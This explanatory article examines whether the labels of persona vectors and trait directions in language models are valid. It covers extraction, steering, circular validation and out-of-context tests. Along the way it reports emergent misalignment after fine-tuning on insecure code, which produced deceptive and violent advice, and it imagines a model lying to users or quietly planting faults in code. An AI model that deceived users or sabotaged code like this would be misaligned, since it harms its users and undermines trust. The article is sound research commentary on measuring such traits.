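# Testing the Labels of Trait Directions in Language Models by Predictions Where the Trait Is Never Mentioned

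## What is a trait direction, and how does it get its name?

A trait direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers that researchers have named after a character trait, such as "evil", "sycophantic" or "humorous". They find it by comparing the model's internal state when it writes text that shows the trait with its state when it writes text that does not. They can then measure how far a text lies along the direction, or push the model along it and see what the model writes. The best-known kind is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in July 2025 and many later papers restate and adapt. A trait direction's name comes from the words the researchers started with, which doesn't guarantee that it fits. One way to test the name is to use the direction to predict the model's behaviour in settings where nobody mentions the trait.

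### Activations, directions and projections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a list of numbers for each token and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds its output to those numbers. The list after a given layer is the token's activation at that layer. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) gives the sizes of two small open models often used in this research. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each activation, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers.

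Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and 3,584 numbers specify a point in a space of 3,584 dimensions. The geometry works as it does on paper, and a direction is an arrow in that space. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out the view behind most of this work, which is that some directions carry meaning and that an activation's position along such a direction reflects how salient that meaning is for the current text.

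Suppose, then, that activations had only two numbers, and that a researcher had found the direction (3, 4). Its length is the square root of 3² + 4², which is 5. Take an activation of (4, 4). The dot product of the two lists comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up: 3 × 4 + 4 × 4 = 28. Dividing by the length of the direction gives 28 / 5 = 5.6, and this is the projection, a single number saying how far the activation lies along the direction. For an activation **a** and a direction **v** the formula is

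$$s = \frac{\mathbf{a} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

An activation of (4, −3) has a projection of 0 because it lies at a right angle to the arrow. An activation of (8, 1) has a projection of 5.6, the same as (4, 4), although the two points are 5 units apart. A projection reduces each activation to one number, so it discards much of the information in an activation of 3,584 numbers.

Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths. The cosine is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96.

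### From a trait word to a vector

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) restates the settings that Chen and colleagues used, and *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) works through a simpler version of the method with examples. The method starts with a trait word and a definition, so researchers choose the label before they look at any activations. For example, *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) defines "sycophantic" as telling people what they want to hear rather than what is true.

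A second, usually larger, language model then writes the materials. In the original recipe, these are five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions that precede the conversation and set how the model should behave), forty questions, and a rubric for scoring the answers. *PERSONA* (2026) also describes generating all three from the description of the trait. The trait therefore enters three more times, either as the word itself or as a paraphrase. Kocielnik and colleagues insert the word into templates such as "Your character is defined by being extremely" followed by the adjective. The empathy prompts of Karny and colleagues convey the meaning without the word "empathy", asking for "compassion and genuine care" on one side and "detachment" on the other. The question "A close friend just lost their job unexpectedly. How would you support them?" also names no trait, but the second model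 wrote it to draw different answers from empathetic and unempathetic speakers.

Next, the model under study answers the questions under both the trait-inducing prompts and the opposed ones. Chen and colleagues used half of the forty questions for extraction and sampled ten responses for each pairing of prompt and question, or 2,000 responses per trait if every prompt is paired with every question. Karny and colleagues used 400. The model writes every response with the trait instruction in its prompt.

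Not every response follows its instruction, so another model, the judge, rates how strongly each one shows the trait, from 0 to 100. Karny and colleagues kept responses to the trait-inducing prompts only if they scored above 50, and responses to the opposed prompts only if they scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also requires a coherence score of at least 50, which removes gibberish. The judge's instructions also contain the trait word, so its interpretation of that word determines which responses are kept. The choice of judge seems to matter little. When Moskvoretskii and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the old and new vectors for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. But both judges used the same trait name and rubric, so their agreement is not evidence that the name is accurate.

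The researchers then average the activations over the tokens of each remaining response. They average these results over all trait-showing responses and, separately, over all trait-suppressing ones, then subtract the second mean from the first. The difference is the persona vector. In the two-number example, suppose the trait-showing responses have activations (4, 7) and (6, 5), with a mean of (5, 6), and the trait-suppressing ones have (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). The persona vector is then (3, 4), the direction used above.

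*SYNC* (2026) justifies subtracting on the grounds that it cancels whatever two answers to the same question share, including their topic. The argument is sound, but subtraction also keeps everything that differs regularly between the two sides, which may include more than the trait. If the compassionate answers also run longer, or address the reader more often, then length and form of address stay in the vector too. Subtraction is the only step that doesn't use the trait word, and it returns a vector for any two sets of texts. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used similar methods to compute vectors for 240 traits and 275 characters, including the ghost and the leviathan. The existence of a vector for a word is therefore weak evidence that the model has anything in it corresponding to that word.

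The recipe gives one vector per layer, so researchers have to choose a layer, and they often use the trait word again to do so. *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports trying the vectors at many layers and keeping, for each trait, the layer at which the judge found the most of the trait in text that was still coherent. Karny and colleagues had a model write system prompts expressing each trait, by name, at levels from 1 to 5, and chose the layer whose projections followed those levels best. At that layer the fit was good for toxicity and empathy, middling for sycophancy (the stated level accounted for a little over half of the variation in the projections) and poor for hallucination (about a third). They count this as validation of the vectors, but the test uses the same words that produced the vectors, so it cannot confirm the label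 by itself. By contrast, *Persona Matters* uses one layer at about half the model's depth for every trait, and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) picks the layer using short neutral prompts that contain no trait words.

### Steering, fine-tuning and the judge's score

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text. With a multiple of 1, the activation (4, 4) becomes (7, 8), and its projection rises from 5.6 to 10.6. The later layers compute from the shifted activation, which changes the text. The model itself does not change, so the effect ends when the researcher stops adding the direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) used multiples from 0 to 2.5.

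Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, which changes its weights, the numbers its layers compute with. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and, for some of the weight matrices, trains two thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a square weight matrix with 3,584 rows, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 115,000 numbers instead of 12.8 million, which is why researchers with modest budgets prefer it. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a simple LoRA can learn to add one fixed vector to every activation. If that vector lies along a trait direction, the fine-tuning has the same effect as steering the model all the time. Real LoRAs add different vectors for different tokens, so this is an idealisation, but it shows how a direction computed from prompts could be relevant to what training does.

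Researchers usually use the judge again to check whether steering or fine-tuning has changed a trait. A model's trait score is the judge's mean rating, from 0 to 100, of its responses to a set of questions. This mean can be misleading. When Zeng and colleagues steered the open model gpt-oss-20b with an "evil" vector, the score peaked at 61.61 with a standard deviation of 44.42. If every response had scored either 0 or 100, the same mean would have come with a standard deviation of about 48.6. Most of the responses must therefore have scored near one end of the scale or the other, rather than near the mean.

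The discovery of emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, made all of this urgent. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the resulting model's answers to questions unrelated to programming included anti-human views and violent and deceptive advice. In a later experiment, Dunefsky and Cohan trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. When they then asked the model whom it would invite to dinner, it named Hitler.

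Beckmann and Butlin favour the explanation that the model already had the harmful capacities, and that training shifts it along an existing "evil" direction because this is easier than learning the narrow habit on its own. They cite Chen and colleagues, who found that persona vectors can be used to predict and control such shifts. If this is right, a researcher might be able to predict the change before training by projecting the training data and the model's own answers onto the direction and comparing the two (the projection difference). But a shift along this direction explains evil conduct only if the label "evil" is accurate.

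### The direction, the label and the behaviour

The term "sycophancy vector" refers to at least three things: a direction, which is a list of a few thousand numbers; a label, which is a word that researchers chose; and a behaviour, such as agreeing with a user's false claim to please them. The shared name implies that the three correspond, but in several known cases they do not.

Several directions can share one label. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three "evil" vectors from the open model OLMo-3-7B, using a description of a malicious character, everyday dialogues, and stories. The vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5 (angles of more than 60 degrees), so they were distinct directions. They were still related, since two random directions in a space this large nearly always have a cosine close to 0. Each vector raised the judge's evil score by 9.9 to 12.8 points on average across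 the three formats, though the effect of the dialogue vector on stories could have been due to chance. The vectors also brought out different kinds of evil. Steering with the dialogue vector produced more harm in the name of ideals and very little sadism. A researcher who had tried only one format would have called its vector "the evil vector" without knowing of the others.

A trait's label can also prevent researchers from extracting its direction. Zeng and colleagues could not extract an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b because the model refuses whenever the word "evil" appears in the system prompt, which leaves no responses showing the trait to average. They then extracted the vector from a version of the model that someone else had fine-tuned to be amoral, and added it to the original model. This vector produced the score of 61.61. The original model could therefore still be steered into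 the behaviour, and the first extraction had failed because of how the model responded to the word. Zeng and colleagues did not compare the vector with random vectors, and they acknowledge that a vector that steers successfully need not be the only or the complete representation of its trait.

Kocielnik and colleagues report the most difficult case for labels, in which some directions labelled as risk-taking changed models' answers about themselves but had no detectable effect on the risks the models took. They built directions for risk-taking in four open models, then steered the models while they filled in personality questionnaires and played two games of chance, one with cards to flip and one with a balloon to pump. Five of the methods built directions from descriptions of a risk-taking or generally bold character. On the questionnaires, these directions clearly outdid random directions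 in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and instrument. In the games, they did so in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games, without any trait description, changed play in all 16 combinations but barely affected the questionnaire answers. One of the five description-based methods was a reduced version of the persona-vector recipe, with twelve questions, a single response to each and no judge to filter the responses, so the full recipe might do better.

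## Why can the words that produced a direction not confirm its label?

The risk-taking directions of Kocielnik and colleagues changed how models described themselves but had no detectable effect on how they played card and balloon games. The researchers could notice this difference because the games were not based on the trait descriptions used to produce the directions. The usual checks on a trait direction rely on questions, rubrics and judges that come from the same description as the direction, so a direction can pass them even when its label is wrong.

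### One definition with three jobs

*PERSONA* reports ten directions for the Big Five personality traits, one for each end of each trait. As in the original recipe, the system prompts, questions and scoring rubric all came from one description of the trait. Half of the questions were used to extract the direction and the other half to check it. The rubric was used to score how much of the trait each steered answer showed. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used one judge template for all four of their traits and changed only the trait definition. The definition therefore influenced the texts used to produce the direction, which of those texts were kept, and how success was judged.

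Suppose a researcher wants a sycophancy direction, but the prompts make the sycophant gushing and the honest character dry. The vector will then contain enthusiasm as well as agreement, perhaps mostly enthusiasm. Steering the model with it makes the answers gush, and the score rises because the judge's rubric counts gushing approval as a sign of sycophancy. The score would have risen even if the vector had no effect on whether the model accepts a false claim, so the label could still be wrong.

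The prompts used to produce a direction can differ in more than the trait on its label. In the prompts of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the sycophant offers "enthusiastic validation", while his opposite gives careful feedback. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) mainly argues that the same evidence fits many different vectors. Its example pair for formality contrasts a professional email about the quarter's results with a text message to a friend about them, so the two differ in medium and audience as well as formality.

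Only the evidence for the label is circular. A persona vector is a difference between activations that the researchers recorded, and if adding it changes the model's text, it has an effect whatever its label. An engineer who only wants lower "evil" scores on similar questions can use the vector without knowing what it represents. The label matters when someone uses it to predict behavior in a new situation, for example that a model with a high "evil" projection will deceive its users.

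A direction can still fail a test that uses the words that produced it. At the strongest setting in *PERSONA*, the "careless" vector raised its trait score from 2.8 to 96.2, but the "self-interested" vector raised its own only from 7.7 to 20.8. A pass is therefore somewhat informative, but less so when researchers drop the traits that do badly. Lu and colleagues, for example, kept a trait only if enough of its prompt pairs produced responses that the judge scored at least 50 points apart.

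### Held-out questions and steering

Held-out questions guard against a vector that merely fits the questions used to extract it. But if the same model wrote all forty questions from the same description, any slant in how it interpreted the trait will affect both the extraction half and the held-out half.

Karny and colleagues validated their directions by comparing projections with the trait levels stated in system prompts. This validation has this weakness because one model (Claude Haiku 3.5) wrote both the extraction prompts and the test prompts. They call the result "predictive validity", but they had chosen the layer by its fit on the same test prompts, which inflates it. They also found that shorter prompts gave larger scores for equivalent content, so something besides the trait affected the scores.

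Karny and colleagues then asked 80 people to design a chatbot and predict its traits. For eleven of fifteen traits, the predictions differed from the vector scores, and the researchers concluded that the participants had misjudged their chatbots. They may be right, but their conclusion assumes that the vector scores are correct. Without a separate measurement of how the chatbots behaved, the disagreement could equally be evidence against the labels.

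*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) shows how much a test's result can depend on its resemblance to the source of the direction. Its steering test used ten forced-choice personality items, five of which overlapped with the questionnaire that supplied the vectors. As the researchers raised the steering strength, the best vectors moved the model's choices in steps from one extreme to the other, without reversals. When they added a character description to the system prompt, the effect disappeared. This doesn't refute the labels, because an explicit description may overpower even a correctly labeled direction, but it limits how much the first result can support them.

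Steering is better evidence than a correlation because the researcher intervenes and the text changes, but it doesn't establish what the change means. Moskvoretskii and colleagues include a text that their model wrote under "evil" steering, about a person thinking over how to deal with people who are different. The person considers manipulating them, and the text then describes its own narrator: "He may be a sociopath, but he may also be a psychopath." The judge scored this text 81.6 out of 100 for evil but only 38.5 for coherence. A direction that makes the model write about villains could produce such a text as easily as a direction that makes the model itself evil.

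### When the same judge selects and scores

Another problem, which can be called shared-judge contamination, arises when the same model selects the responses for extraction and later scores the steered text, as GPT-4.1-mini did in the experiments of Moskvoretskii and colleagues. If the judge wrongly rates blunt responses as evil, it will keep them for extraction, and the vector will contain bluntness. The same judge will then rate the blunt steered answers as evil, which inflates the score.

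A second judge helps only if it doesn't make the same error as the first. *PERSONA* used judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and their scores for the strongly steered "inventive" answers were 96.1, 95.5 and 96.8. To address the concern of "evaluation circularity", it also had three experts score 200 responses without knowing how strongly the model had been steered. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.91 with the judge's, which is good evidence that the steered text reads to people as nervous or outgoing. But the experts used the judge's rubric, so their agreement can't show whether the rubric also rewards something other than the trait.

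Language-model judges can also share an error that people don't. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' questionnaire answers with ratings of their behaviour. The study didn't involve directions, so it is only an analogy. On a factor called responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the ratings of language-model judges but at 0.18 with those of human raters. The difference was significant (p = 0.04), but this was a single test on 25 models with no correction for multiple comparisons, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. If the pattern holds up, agreement between a model's self-description and a model judge's rating is weak evidence of how people would rate the model's behaviour.

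Withholding the trait word from the judge is a partial remedy. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026), the judge sees answers with and without steering and names the most prominent concept that steering introduced. If it answers "melodrama" for an "evil" vector, the researcher has a reason to doubt the label that a judge scoring only evil could not provide. But the extraction prompts are unchanged, and the steered text may still display whatever accompanied the trait in them.

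A stable trait score does not show that the label is correct. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, turn persona vectors into a trait score. They have a judge score the model under trait-promoting and trait-avoiding prompts, then measure how far along the vector the model's activations lie under a neutral prompt. If the two judged scores are 90 and 10, and the neutral activations lie a quarter of the way from the low end to the high end, the trait score is 10 + 0.25 × (90 − 10) = 30. They report that rewording the questions changes this score much less than it changes questionnaire scores. This shows reliability, meaning that repeated measurements agree, but a formula that always returned 30 would be perfectly reliable without measuring the trait. The questionnaire that Contreras built also had high internal consistency,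 yet its average correlation with human ratings of behaviour was 0.09.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran two controls to check that their vectors did more than disturb the model. In the first, they added a random direction at the same layer and strength as the persona vector. In the second, they took the responses used to compute the real vector, flipped each one's label (trait-showing or trait-suppressing) with probability one half, and subtracted the means as before. They repeated each control three times for four traits, at five stages of the model's pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text.

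The controls barely moved the trait scores, while the real vectors moved them 3 to 10 times as much. The real sycophancy vector raised the sycophancy score by as much as 42.5 points, while its controls lowered the score in 8 of 10 cases. These results rule out the explanations that a push of this size in any direction would raise the score, or that any division of the same responses into two groups would give a vector that raises it.

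They leave the name untouched. Write the persona vector as

$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{t} + \mathbf{c}$$

where **t** is the part of the difference that comes from the trait and **c** is the part that comes from whatever regularly accompanies it, such as tone or length. Shuffling puts roughly half of each kind of response into each group, so **t** and **c** both cancel and only chance variation remains. A random direction in thousands of dimensions also contains almost nothing of either. Both controls therefore compare **t** + **c** with noise. If **t** were zero and the judge were responding to **c** alone, the real vector would still win.

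### A reasoning direction that favoured one answer

Yuan and Vlachos (2026) examined a case where it is easy to identify the unwanted feature that accompanied the intended one, in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. The direction was supposed to capture correct reasoning rather than a character trait, but it was also a difference between two means. Models read pairs of statements and had to answer "entailment" if the second followed from the first, or "contradiction" if it conflicted with the first. For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", while "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to Alice".

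The small open model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost regardless of the question. It got nearly all of the 11,427 entailment items right and all 4,957 contradiction items wrong. Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation on its failures from the mean activation on its successes, which in theory gives a direction for reasoning correctly. But the successes were entailment items and the failures were contradiction items, so the subtraction separates the two answer words as well as right from wrong. Telling these apart would require contradiction items that the model got right, and there were none. Yuan and Vlachos call this the label-outcome confound, where "label" means the answer word, and expect such a vector to capture a preference for one answer.

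When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only to contradiction items, the model got every one right. The vector would probably also pass on a thousand new contradiction items with different names and relationships, because a model that always answers "contradiction" makes no mistakes on such a test. They also added the vector to 500 items of the kind that the model already handled well. Accuracy fell from 99.6 to 40.4 per cent, and all 298 errors were false answers of "contradiction".

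Other results support the same conclusion. Adding the vector only at the final answer reproduced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the model's written reasoning produced none. On the contradiction items, directly raising the model's score for the answer word worked as well as adding the vector.

The shuffled-label control did not reveal the problem here. A vector from shuffled successes and failures also "fixed" every contradiction item, whereas the controls of Moskvoretskii and colleagues had done almost nothing. Yuan and Vlachos attribute this to the shuffled vector remaining close to the direction for the answer word. Shuffling should cancel the difference between the answers, but the leftover noise may be largest along the line where the activations vary most, and rescaling the vector to a standard length may then bring it back to full strength.

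The paper's figures need some caution. According to its formula, the vector should point towards "entailment", but adding it made Llama answer "contradiction". The paper also describes weak steering as ineffective, while one of its tables gives perfect accuracy at several of those strengths. If that table covers steering on every item, weaker steering corrected the model's errors on contradictions without causing errors elsewhere, which would conflict with the paper's conclusion. The confound doesn't depend on these figures, because it follows from which items the model got right and wrong.

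Trait directions carry the same risk whenever the responses that show the trait have something else in common. Moskvoretskii and colleagues' evil Alex finds "a deep, unsettling satisfaction in the pain he orchestrates", so the direction may capture melodrama as well as malice, and responses to open-ended test questions can show both. Here a researcher can fill in the missing cases by writing evil responses that are dull and kind ones that are theatrical. Moskvoretskii and colleagues did part of this. For the story-based version of their "evil" vector, they had a model draft example stories in a plain, matter-of-fact tone, and that vector also raised the evil score. This is modest evidence that their vectors contain more than melodrama.

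### An old objection to naming causes after their effects

Calling a direction "evil" does not help explain a model's cruel answers if the only reason for the name is that the direction accompanies answers that a judge finds cruel. A would-be doctor gives the same kind of explanation in the mock examination that ends Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), when he says that opium makes people sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power of causing sleep. His answer does place the cause in the opium rather than in the patient's expectations, and a steering experiment places a cause at a particular layer of the model, but the names "dormitive virtue" and "evil" add no further information.

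Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a trait can explain the behavior it was inferred from. B. F. Skinner, in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), objected to explaining a person's fighting by an instinct of pugnacity when the fighting was the only evidence for the instinct. Walter Mischel, in *Personality and Assessment* (1968), supported the objection with evidence that scores on trait questionnaires seldom correlated much above 0.3 with what people did in particular situations. Defenders of traits replied that a trait inferred from some of a person's acts can explain others without circularity. This works only if the two sets of acts are really different and the prediction from one to the other could fail.

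Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl described how to run such a test in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955). They were concerned with attributes, such as anxiety, that no single observation can define. They argued that the term for such an attribute gets its meaning from a network of claims connecting it to other attributes and to observations. A researcher validates a psychological test by deriving predictions from this network and checking them. If a prediction fails, the test may not measure the attribute, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment may have been flawed. For an "evil" direction, the network might include the claims that politely worded advice written to ruin someone should have a high projection, and that a model pushed along the direction should lie more often when lying hurts people.

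Every measure has to start from some definition, so it is no defect of the persona-vector recipe that it begins with a word. Nobody could look for an evil direction without first deciding roughly what "evil" means. The makers of early thermometers also began with what felt hot and cold. People had good reason to trust thermometers over those feelings because the readings agreed with facts that nobody had used to build them, such as the fact that equal amounts of hot and cold water mix to a temperature about halfway between the two. The problem arises when a trait direction is checked only against the materials that its definition produced.

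A stricter version of the reply would define "evil" as whatever the rubric scores. The label could then hardly be wrong, but it would no longer support the conclusions people want it for, which are about deception, sabotage and other things outside the rubric.

### Predictive validity as a way out

Predictive validity is how well a measure forecasts a separately measured outcome. An entrance exam has it if the scores forecast later grades given by someone other than the person who set the exam. For a trait direction, the researcher would compute projections, use them to predict some later behaviour, and measure that behaviour without using the extraction prompts or the rubric. Karny and colleagues' result doesn't show predictive validity, because the trait word was used to produce both the projections and the levels they were supposed to match.

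A test is more informative when the rival labels predict different outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks an "evil" vector is equally likely to represent malice or melodrama. Steering with it has a 95 per cent chance of raising the judge's score if it represents malice, and a 90 per cent chance if it represents melodrama, so a higher score raises the probability of malice only from 50 to about 51 per cent. The researcher could instead forecast whether the model quietly plants a fault in a piece of code, which melodrama should not affect. If the forecast has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding under malice and a 20 per cent chance under melodrama, a success raises the probability of malice from 50 to about 78 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a dozen successful steering tests of the usual kind may provide less evidence than one successful forecast about a different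 kind of behaviour, especially since the dozen would share the same weaknesses.

*PERSONA* reports something close to such an outcome. The researchers steered Qwen2.5-7B with each vector and counted how often it complied with requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts unrelated to the Big Five. The unsteered model complied with 25.3 per cent. The "careless" vector raised the figure to 29.1 per cent and the "nervous" vector lowered it to 21.1 per cent, as one might guess from their names. The "inventive" vector produced the largest increase, to 29.8 per cent. The "self-interested" vector made almost no difference, but it had also barely changed the score for its own trait. *PERSONA* interprets these changes after the fact and gives no margins of error, so they are weak evidence for or against any of the names. If the researchers had written down a forecast for each vector beforehand,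 the results could have counted against the names. They would also have needed to show that each vector predicts its own trait better than it predicts the others, which psychologists call discriminant validity.

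## When does a test count as out of context?

The harmful requests in *PERSONA* were a more informative test of its directions than another trait score would have been, because those requests have nothing to do with the Big Five. An out-of-context test deliberately uses inputs that neither name the trait nor resemble the material from which researchers extracted the direction. A direction that captures only the wording or style of that material should therefore fail.

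### The conditions

For a test to count as out of context, its inputs must not contain the trait word or any synonym of it. If a prompt about flatterers projects strongly onto a "sycophantic" direction, this may show only that the model has learned that "flatterer" and "sycophantic" are related. The inputs must also differ from the extraction material in topic and format. If the direction was extracted from requests for personal feedback, the test might use a code review or a tax question.

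The result is poor evidence about the label unless the test meets two more conditions. First, the researcher has to fix the direction, the layer and the predicted outcome before looking at any results. Otherwise, a researcher testing a model with 32 layers has 32 chances to succeed. If each layer had an independent 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95³², or about 81 per cent. Neighbouring layers give similar projections, so the real figure is lower, but probably still well above 5 per cent. Second, the researcher has to measure the outcome without using the trait's definition, for example by counting the files that an agent deletes rather than using a judge's rating on the original rubric.

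Splitting the persona vector into **t** (the trait) and **c** (whatever accompanied it) shows why the choice of inputs matters. Let **d** be the difference between the activations of two test texts. The difference between their projections is

$$\Delta s = \frac{\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{t} + \mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Suppose the vector (3, 4) is the sum of a malice component, (3, 0), and a melodrama component, (0, 4). If two texts differ only in melodrama, by (0, 2), their projections onto the vector differ by 8 / 5 = 1.6. That is more than the 6 / 5 = 1.2 between two texts that differ only in malice, by (2, 0). A good test therefore uses texts that differ little in melodrama, so that **d** · **c** is close to zero. Changing the topic doesn't guarantee this, because texts about tax can also differ in melodrama.

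An out-of-context test is different from out-of-context reasoning, which is a model's ability to use information from training that does not appear in the prompt. In *Taken Out of Context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, one of which answers in German. A model could then answer in German when asked to respond as that chatbot, even though the prompt contained neither the description nor an example. "Context" there means the prompt, while in "out-of-context test" it means the setting in which researchers extracted the direction.

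### A scale of distance

The table lists five kinds of test, from those whose inputs are closest to the extraction material to those whose inputs are furthest from it. Each has an invented example for a "sycophantic" direction.

| Test inputs | Example | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | Another request for feedback, from the model that wrote the extraction questions | Topic, tone, length, and the judge's slant |
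| Trait adjectives | An instruction to answer as a "fawning" or a "blunt" person | The meaning of the trait word |
| Implied situations | A user gets a date wrong in passing while asking for a summary | Topic and emotional tone |
| Training data on other topics | Maths solutions that go along with a pupil's mistake | Tone, length, and the judge who scores the trained model |
| Meaningless numbers | Lists of numbers that a sycophantic model wrote | Length and format of the lists, and the same judge |

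The order is rough, because a test can be far from the extraction material in one respect and near in another. A new question may avoid the trait word, which an adjective test cannot do, but it usually shares its author, format and topic with the extraction questions. If the judge uses the extraction rubric, the score is not independent of the extraction material, however remote the test's inputs are. This applies whether a researcher uses projections of training data to forecast how a model will behave after fine-tuning or trains the model on number sequences with no readable content.

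Karny and colleagues' prompts, which stated a trait at levels from 1 to 5, belong with the trait adjectives. Kocielnik and colleagues' card and balloon games are implied situations, since a player can take risks without anyone mentioning risk-taking.

### Trait adjectives are still trait words

One test in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* stays close to its source, though it can look like generalisation. The researchers had the open model Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, including Tony Soprano and Hermione Granger. The answers gave each character five trait scores, and the short explanations given with them served as a description of the character. The model then answered ten general questions with each description in its prompt.

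To find the directions, the researchers used linear regression instead of subtracting two means. For each trait and layer, they looked for weights **w** and a constant *b* that best satisfied

$$s \approx \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{a} + b$$

where *s* is a trait score and **a** is the mean activation for all characters with that score. The list of weights is the direction. One advantage over the usual recipe is that it uses the whole range of scores and not only the two extremes.

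The researchers then wrote prompts asking the model to answer in keeping with adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of a trait. They projected the activation at the last token of each prompt onto the trait directions. The projections cleanly separated the two groups of adjectives for every trait, most clearly in the middle to late layers, and the researchers concluded that the directions capture more than the questionnaire items.

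Trait adjectives differ from the questionnaire's statements, but testing a direction on them is still a lexical test. Psychologists arrived at the Big Five largely by studying which trait adjectives go together when people describe themselves and others, so these adjectives nearly define the traits. An extraversion direction that comes from agreement with "I am the life of the party" and then responds to "talkative" has generalized from one wording of the definition to another. The format hardly changes either, since both stages describe a personality in the prompt and ask the model to answer accordingly. The result rules out a direction that depends on the questionnaire's exact sentences or on particular characters, but it doesn't show that an extraverted answer would have a high projection onto the direction if nobody had described the speaker. When the researchers steered the model with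 these directions on open-ended questions, they saw little change in its answers, though they relied on reading the outputs and suggest that the effects may have been subtle.

### Stories that show an emotion without naming it

A story can convey fear through what a character does, without using any word for fear. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes how Anthropic used such stories to extract emotion directions from its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels of these directions raise the same problem as trait labels, although emotions are passing states rather than character traits. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding", and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each emotion. They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations.

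Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the extraction on Gemma 2 27B, an open model not trained as an assistant. Hollowell used twelve stories for each pairing of 100 topics with the 171 emotions, or 205,200 in all, and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point a story has usually established its emotion. Each emotion's vector is its mean activation minus the mean over all 171 emotions. Because the raw vectors also responded to things unrelated to emotion, Hollowell then removed from every vector the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

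Hollowell generated new stories with the original prompt and checked 300 of them by hand. None contained its emotion word or an obvious variant, and 298 clearly depicted the right emotion, although Hollowell was the only coder. The resulting vectors do more than detect emotion words. When a document not used for extraction contained a vector's emotion word, the vector's activation was highest on that word only 6.1 per cent of the time.

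Even when the word is left out, other words can still give clues. Hollowell found that much of the vectors' arrangement, including the grouping of similar emotions, is already present in the model's static token embeddings, the fixed numbers that each token has before any layer processes it. On the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, positions correlated with human ratings at 0.48 in these embeddings and 0.72 two-thirds of the way through the model, so vocabulary alone accounts for much of that pattern. On the scale from calm to excited, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.67, so most of that pattern depends on how the model combines the words.

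Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026) set a stricter ban in *Reading Between The Lines*, which uses emotion directions to compare real witnesses in legal depositions with simulated ones. They instructed Claude Opus 4.5 to write 125 stories for each of 23 emotions without using the emotion word or any direct synonym. The stories had to convey the feeling only through behaviour, dialogue, thoughts, bodily sensations and surroundings. The researchers extracted the directions from another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at layer 21 of 32.

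They then took 40 new stories per emotion and ranked the 23 directions by how strongly each story activated them. The correct direction had a mean rank of 3.9, compared with 12 by chance. This is better evidence than a rise on a single scale, because any of the 22 other labels could have ranked higher. But the test stories have the same kind of author and the same format as the extraction stories. If Claude Opus 4.5 tends to give its angry characters clenched jaws, the direction may respond to clenched jaws, and it would then rank well on the new stories too. The ban applies only to the text of the stories, and the model that wrote them was still given the emotion word to write to.

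Depositions would be a much more distant test. Vetticaden and colleagues projected 55 real transcripts and 100 simulated ones onto the 23 directions and compared how the projections rose and fell during questioning. The mean correlation between real and simulated testimony was 0.148, which was small but higher than in any of 1,000 random reorderings. This is some evidence about the simulator but almost none about the labels, because both sides of the comparison use the same directions, and a direction that really tracked long answers could also produce a correlation. Nobody rated how anxious or hostile the witnesses were. Vetticaden and colleagues call the analysis exploratory and recommend comparing the projections with human ratings of the witnesses' demeanour.

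### A rising dose and a cornered assistant

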